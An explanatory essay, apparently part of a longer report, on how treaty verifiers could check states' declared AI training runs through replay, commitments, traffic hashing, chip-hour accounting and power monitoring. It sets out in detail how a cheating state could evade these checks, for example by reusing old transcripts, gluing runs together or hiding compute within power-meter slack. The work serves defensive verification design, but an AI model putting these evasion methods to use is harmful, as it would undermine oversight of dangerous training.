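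Most of a state's loss would have to come from how others respond. They could impose sanctions, stop selling it chips or end their own compliance. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so a cheater may expect some governments not to act. If it thinks they will respond only half the time, the response has to be twice as severe to deter it equally. In the case with one false segment and five checks, the response would have to inflict a loss 38 times the cheater's gain.

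A rival's threat to stop complying is the easiest to believe because the rival can carry it out alone and may benefit from doing so. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors make random visits to its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A state that values its rival's restraint has something to lose by cheating, but the threat will not deter a state that expects to win an unrestricted race.

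Other governments also need convincing evidence. *Calling Out Cheaters* notes that in the basic cryptographic model of covert cheating, an honest party can detect a violation but not prove it to a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish as proof. Under a treaty, the record of a dispute game could serve as such proof, provided other governments accept the referee or can repeat the final calculation.

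In one respect, deterrence should work better on states than on providers. A provider that cheats may lose only its deposit, because it can return under a new name. Since a state cannot do this, evidence that it cheated once would count against it in every later inspection and negotiation, which increases *L* without requiring a deposit.

### The covert adversary

Shavit's proposal relies on an idea that Aumann and Lindell developed in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They argue that companies and governments may be willing to cheat but often can't risk the embarrassment and damage to their reputation if they are caught. A protocol therefore only needs to detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, which they call the deterrence factor.

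Their protocol works much like sampled replay. One party prepares two encrypted copies of a program, and the other opens one at random to check it, which detects a false copy half the time. With ten copies, all but one of which are opened, the chance of detection, called the deterrence factor, rises to 9/10. This probability applies to each attempt to cheat, so a party that cheats in only one of a hundred sessions can be caught only in that session.

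Cankaya argues that this favors the verifier, because a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, while an openly hostile one can try as often as it likes. Even if each set of checks had only a 5 percent chance of detecting a falsified segment, a state that falsified one segment in each of 14 runs would have a 49 percent chance of escaping detection.

Cankaya points out that the state could build a replica of the verification system, test attacks in secret and use only the ones that work reliably. Testing would not help it predict which segments the verifier will draw, as long as the draw is truly random. But if the state found a way to make a false transcript replay correctly, checking more segments would not help the verifier.

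A more basic objection to assuming a covert adversary is that a state may stop caring about exposure. Aumann and Lindell themselves warn that some parties will weigh the risk of being caught against the benefits and cheat anyway. In an AI race, the gain from continuing increases as a state's lead grows, while sanctions from weaker rivals may hurt less. The state could comply for years, then expel the inspectors once it believed that nobody could catch up.

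Random checks cannot prevent this, but they can make it harder to build such a lead in secret. The verifier has to detect a violation while other states can still respond. Shavit's calculation guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because snapshots from the permitted part of a run don't show a violation. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, he suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the limit and sampling chips continuously. This requires more inspections, and other governments may still ignore the warning it gives them.

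### Telling error from intent

Networks can tolerate some unfair penalties. *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking answers from language models, allows for small differences between honest results. Its proof guarantees only that an honest answer passes the initial check more than half the time. If someone disputes the outcome, a larger group of verifiers repeats the check, which can reduce the chance of error to any chosen level. The protocol automatically fines verifiers who disagree with the accepted outcome, whether they lied or had a faulty machine. Operators can treat an occasional fine as a business expense and buy better hardware.

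A government cannot treat an accusation of violating a treaty as a business expense. Suppose honest hardware causes a mismatch in one replay out of 10,000, and a treaty checks five segments in each of 1,000 runs a year. Those 5,000 replays will produce a false alarm every two years on average. If one run a year contains a single false segment, the same checks will find it only once in 20 years on average. There will then be ten false alarms for every real violation found, and a guilty government that blames its hardware will be able to cite many earlier false alarms.

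Cankaya's working paper treats this attribution problem as a condition for deterrence. A covert adversary has less to fear if it can pass off a violation as a malfunction, but punishing every malfunction would destroy the agreement. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. His design separates three results:

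- If the prover cannot supply the data behind a hash it committed to, it has failed the check outright.
- If the data match the hash but the replay gives a different result, the prover may have misreported the job or its settings, or the equipment may have failed. This requires an investigation.

The strict rule for missing data makes sense because the prover controls its own storage and can keep backups. It would still punish a government that lost its records in a fire, so a treaty might require copies at more than one site.

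Cankaya has not worked out the steps for investigating a mismatch, and asks experts what could carry over from verifying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An obvious first step would be to repeat the segment on another machine. If the new result matches the prover's, the verifier's first machine was probably at fault. If the mismatch remains, investigators can use the dispute game to find the operation where it began, and engineers can examine the chip that performed it.

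The number of mismatches is also evidence. With the error rate assumed above, honest hardware would produce five or more false alarms in fewer than one year out of 5,000, so a prover with that many would need to explain them. But a covert adversary could do the same calculation and keep its violations within the normal error rate, so investigators can't simply dismiss an isolated mismatch.

A treaty could set a response to unexplained mismatches that doesn't depend on whether the prover meant to cheat. For example, it could require the prover to return to the last checkpoint before the mismatch and repeat the run from there under closer supervision. This would take up some of an honest prover's computing time. If the prover had cheated, it would remove whatever the declared model had gained from the false segment, although the prover might have kept a secret copy. Sanctions could wait until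 the investigation had established intent or the prover had refused to repeat the work.

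## What a matching replay leaves unproved

In a decentralized network, the client chooses the model, data and settings, and needs only a result that matches them. Under a treaty, the prover makes those choices, so a matching replay shows only that the program the prover handed over produces the declared output.

Verde's referee can settle some disputes by comparing a provider's records with the client's graph of operators. But if the prover supplies the graph, it can contain the violation, even if the dispute game works perfectly. Baker and colleagues describe a prover whose "training" code does no training and instead overwrites the old weights with finished ones that the prover has encoded in the data. An honest verifier who runs this code gets the same bits, so there is nothing to dispute.

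### Correct, authentic and complete

A treaty verifier needs to establish three claims about a prover's declarations:

- Correctness: the declared program and inputs produce the declared output.
- Authenticity: the declaration describes what the prover's chips really did.
- Completeness: the prover ran nothing else that the treaty covers.

Replay tests whether a transcript is correct, but a correct transcript may not be an authentic record of what the hardware did in the declared period. Suppose a state trained a harmless model last year and kept the transcript. This year it uses the same data center for 30 days to train a model on forbidden pathogen data, then submits last year's transcript as the record of those 30 days. Every segment would replay bit for bit, so replay alone would not detect the substitution.

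A declaration can also be correct and authentic but incomplete. Suppose the state trains the harmless model during those 30 days, exactly as declared, but uses only 6,000 of its 10,000 chips. It trains the forbidden model on the other 4,000, and the transcript contains no evidence of this.

A network client would not object in either case. A provider that answers from last year's files still delivers the model the client ordered, and the client does not care about the provider's other chips.

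Baker and colleagues divide their two verification tasks into subgoals that partly match these claims. For declared uses of AI chips, the verifier checks that the declaration is accurate (1.A), which covers both correctness and authenticity, and that the declared work complies with the rules (1.B). A state might meet 1.A but violate 1.B by openly declaring a dataset that contains forbidden sequences and hoping that nobody notices. For undeclared uses, the verifier looks for hidden work on known computers (2.A) and for hidden computers (2.B).

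A cheater will usually choose the subgoal where it is least likely to get caught. If replay exposes 99 percent of false declarations but inspectors would find only 20 percent of hidden data centers, the system offers about 20 percent protection. Violations can also add up across subgoals. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a state could exceed the limit by hiding 6 × 10²⁴ in a false declaration and another 6 × 10²⁴ in undeclared chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, such as testing each subgoal at half the limit.

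### Proof-of-Learning and faked transcripts

Shavit borrowed partial replay from Proof-of-Learning, a test of model ownership. The test was meant to stop a thief who has only the final weights and the unordered data from faking a training transcript. The verifier retrains a few segments and checks that the starting weights look random.

Attackers got fake transcripts past these checks, and Shavit wrote in 2023 that the field relied on heuristics and that no protocol had been proved secure. Requiring the replay to match bit for bit would prevent forgers from exploiting the tolerance for small differences. It would not stop a prover from submitting code that overwrites the weights, because replaying that code produces exactly the same weights.

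Because a state is better equipped than a thief to forge a transcript, Shavit defines a stricter goal, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It consists of rules for how the prover trains and reports, plus a procedure for the verifier. The procedure must accept a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. A transcript counts as a fake if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a set amount. The protocol must then meet two conditions:

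- It is *J*-efficient, meaning that the verifier's procedure takes at most time *J*.
- It is *F*-hard, meaning that no method that takes less than time *F* can turn the true transcript into a fake that passes with a probability above 1 − δ₂.

A treaty needs a small *J* and a large *F*. If *F* were ten times the original run, a state that had trained for 30 days would need another 300 days on the same cluster to produce a convincing fake. The value of δ₂ also matters, because at 0.1 a protocol could meet the second condition even if a fake passed 80 percent of the time. Few governments would call such a test reliable. Shavit left later researchers to find a protocol that meets the definition.

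Random sampling is especially weak against what Baker and colleagues call "glue-ing", in which a prover presents parts of different runs as one. In the running example, a state could hide the first 50,000 steps of a forbidden run by declaring 50,000 harmless steps in their place and joining them to the genuine second half. Every segment except the one containing the join replays correctly. A verifier who checks five of the 100 segments has a 5 percent chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, as well as fully replaying a few.

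### Committing before training starts

A prover can invent a transcript more easily once it knows which weights the transcript has to produce. Shavit suggests that the prover commit to its settings and all its training batches before the first step. The chip's firmware would log a hash of this commitment, proving that it came before any later snapshot of the weights. If the prover then trained on pathogen data and the firmware took a snapshot in the third week, the prover would need a harmless transcript that led to exactly those weights, and it would have had to commit to that transcript before it knew the weights.

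Commitment alone does not stop a state from submitting last year's run, because the state can commit to an old transcript as easily as to a new one. Baker and colleagues recommend starting weights and a data order that the verifier can confirm are random. If the verifier contributes to the random seed after the state has committed to its data, last year's run will not match the new seed, and the state would have to train the harmless model again.

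The prover could still do the declared work on other computers, or after the declared 30 days. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover share intermediate results more often, which would show that they existed by a certain date. A state with enough spare chips elsewhere could still meet this requirement, so the commitments prove that somebody did the declared work in the declared period, but not which chips did it.

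A known seed also prevents a prover from splitting a long run into several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to begin with weights generated from a short seed. Fine-tuning would need an exception because it starts from an existing model, and the verifier would have to trace that model's history back to a declared run. Baker and colleagues include a similar requirement for models that serve many users.

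In reinforcement learning, the prover can't commit to all its data in advance, because the model generates much of it during the run. Shavit says he sees no obvious way to extend his method to this case. Randomizing the order of the data doesn't work either, since each batch depends on the current weights.

A prover could commit in stages, publishing hashes of the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring program and the random seed before the run, then a hash of each batch of answers before training on it. This would prevent it from inventing all the answers afterward, but at each stage it would still know the current weights and could choose answers that pushed them in a direction it wanted. The verifier would still have to regenerate a sample of answers, which requires the record of model versions and batch sizes described earlier. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to check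 that a prover did not generate its data in a way that helps an attack, but they do not offer a finished method.

### Testing the program and the data

Baker and colleagues call their broader approach partial re-execution with constraints. The verifier replays a sample of segments and also checks that the run has the properties of ordinary training. Against code that overwrites the weights, they propose requiring every training program to have the form

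*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ),

where *W*ᵢ are the weights before step *i* and *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on that step's batch. The function *u* is the update rule, such as Adam. The verifier runs the parts of the program separately, so *u* receives only gradients and cannot read finished weights from the data. The treaty could also limit *u* to, say, 10,000 characters of code, and the verifier could replace the backward pass with its own version. A prover who wanted to smuggle in finished weights would have to do so through the forward pass or the formula for the error, and inspectors could concentrate on those.

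Another test comes from a 2023 paper by Choi and colleagues, on which Baker and colleagues draw. It relies on models tending to do slightly better on data they have just seen. If the checkpoint at step 50,000 does no better on the batches declared just before it than on those declared just after it, the prover may not have trained on the declared data. The verifier only has to run the model on some of the batches, without retraining it, so it could test every checkpoint, which would help against glued transcripts.

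The data needs its own checks, because a prover could disguise pathogen sequences as something else. The verifier can compare the data's word frequencies with what is normal for such data, ask the prover to show where a random sample came from, or test how well an existing model predicts the data. Each test has gaps. For instance, a state could publish a text containing a hidden message and later cite it as an innocent public source.

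Baker and colleagues concede that researchers have tested these constraints only in limited experiments and that someone may find new attacks. Shavit thinks the verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to its transcript without knowing which tests will follow. He suggests keeping some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Secret tests would be hard to combine with a dispute game, in which both sides agree on the program beforehand. If a run failed a secret test, the verifier would have to either reveal the test to prove the failure or ask others to accept the result without proof.

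### Hashing what enters and leaves a data center

To tie a transcript to real machines, the verifier needs records that were not written by the prover. Shavit uses the snapshots inside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting the records at the edge of the data center, where a gateway on every outside connection would hash all traffic. As in Cankaya's auditing design, the verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover must later account for a sample of them.

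Before hashing a message, the gateway overwrites parts of its header that the sender could otherwise choose freely and changes the message's timing. This removes two places where the sender could hide information. The overwriting uses random numbers that both sides generate together and neither can control.

If the state that reused last year's transcript sent its pathogen model to a laboratory elsewhere, the hashes of that traffic would not match anything in the declared run. The transfer would be 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight. If the state sent the harmless weights instead, their hashes would match, but the forbidden model would still be in the data center.

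Hidden training can therefore still happen behind the gateway, which Cankaya and colleagues present as a way to keep the results from getting out. A state could store the resulting model on site until leaving the treaty. The method also assumes that guards watch the building, since otherwise someone could carry the model out on a disk.

Replays of this traffic should match exactly, so that the prover cannot hide messages in small differences between answers. Some traffic, such as temperature readings from the chips, does not come from a computation that can be replayed, so a treaty would have to limit how much of it may leave.

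For as long as the agreement requires, the prover would also have to store everything the gateway hashes. A chatbot that sends its answer one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, or 200 GB for a billion tokens. Cankaya and colleagues want the design to work in data centers with 100,000 chips or more, but so far it is only a specification. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

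Taps on the cables between the chips could show the calculations themselves. Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips or in the same package.

### Accounting for chip time

Compute accounting checks whether the declared work explains how long the chips were running. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates

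explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, so the verifier assumes the prover used its chips efficiently and treats any extra hours as unexplained.

An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. At 40 percent utilization, a declared run of 10²⁵ operations accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours. If the prover's engineers have secretly reached 50 percent, they need only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.4 million chip-hours are enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times the number used to train the language model Chinchilla.

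A prover can also exaggerate its declared work to cover hidden work. It might declare the same job twice, include calculations that its chips never performed, or declare answers that it could have predicted without running the full model. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicates, search the code for unused operations, and ask for intermediate results. They consider unused operations the hardest to find. Replay alone does not reveal them, because a program padded with unused operations still reproduces the same output.

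### How much work can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter outside the prover's control might limit how much hidden work a chip could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea on Nvidia's A100. They describe the power *P* that a chip draws as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy per operation and *P*₀ the power used for everything else. The meter shows only *P*. In their measurements, *r* ranged from 0.79 picojoules, for 8-bit multiplications of zeros, to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers. The same reading can therefore come from a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work.

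Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, *r* can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. If the verifier assumes the high end, a cheater can run the declared work at the low end and use the energy difference for hidden 8-bit operations. These take 0.51 picojoules each, so the cheater can run about two for every declared operation.

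The hidden work also needs time on the chip. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42 percent of the available time, leaving 58 percent. The chip can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so hidden work at 8 bits could fit 1.16 times as many operations into that remainder as the chip could perform at 16 bits in the whole period.

That figure is an upper bound, and there may be no single schedule that reaches it. But the researchers also built a real attack, in which a cheating run used the same total energy as an honest one and hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. Over a year, that would be about five months of full-speed computing.

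The bound falls if the verifier knows more. In this table, each row adds a condition to those above it:

| What the verifier knows in addition to the power reading | Hidden work it cannot rule out (share of the chip's capacity) |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work resembles one of two language-model components the researchers measured | 0.071 |
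| That the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

Replay also shows the verifier how much energy the declared work should have used. But chips use more energy per operation at higher clock speeds, and the meter does not show the clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know that speed, the bound stays near 1 even after a replay. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for reliably determining it. Their figure of 0.34 also assumes nearly identical hardware on both sides. With chips from different manufacturers, they estimate about 0.54.

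All of these figures assume that the declared work took place. If a state submits last year's transcript, none of it did, and the whole chip was free for other work. Wrongly accepting a transcript as authentic therefore undermines the calculation of completeness. The experiments also used the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter, and the researchers do not offer a version of the bound for a whole data center.

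### Recognizing training from its power use

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work is running. In large training runs, all the chips compute at once, then exchange gradients, which takes less power. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

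In simulations of a data center that had declared that it was running inference, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The researchers then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme changes in the amount of work per step succeeded, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same quality.

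Kimpson and colleagues did not test the method on a real data center, and other workloads with a similar cycle can trigger it. The method also establishes less than a treaty would require. A site that has declared a training run is expected to show this cycle, so detecting it would not reveal that the state was training on pathogen data instead.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead looks for any departure from the declared work. He clamped a current sensor around a supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of the declared work, which was inference and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods of training, including training disguised in five ways. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference,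 typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The weak point is the recording of declared work, because the prover controls the chip while the verifier records. If an honest prover leaves out one kind of work, constant alarms reveal the mistake, but if a dishonest prover secretly trains during the recording, the system may learn to accept training. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods that set the alarm threshold. The system then missed one form of hidden training completely. A simple test would not have exposed the problem, because the system raised no extra alarms on declared work and still recognized ordinary training.

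These results come from one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this detector. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so a treaty that used such alarms would still need investigators to find out what it was.

### Which claims do network protocols address?

Truebit, Agatha, opML and Verde all address correctness. A treaty's referee could use their dispute games to decide whether a declared program produces the declared output, no matter who wrote the program.

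The networks help only a little with authenticity. A blockchain records when a provider published a hash, so it can show that a transcript existed before anyone chose which part to check. Two states could use a public record in the same way. But the hash does not identify the machines that did the work, and the networks have no need to identify them.

None of the four protocols checks whether all work has been declared. Each starts with a job that a client has ordered or a result that someone has submitted, so undeclared work never enters the dispute game. Treaty verifiers would have to look for it with chip inspections, traffic hashes and power meters, and the evidence for the last two so far consists of a design, simulations and experiments on individual GPUs.
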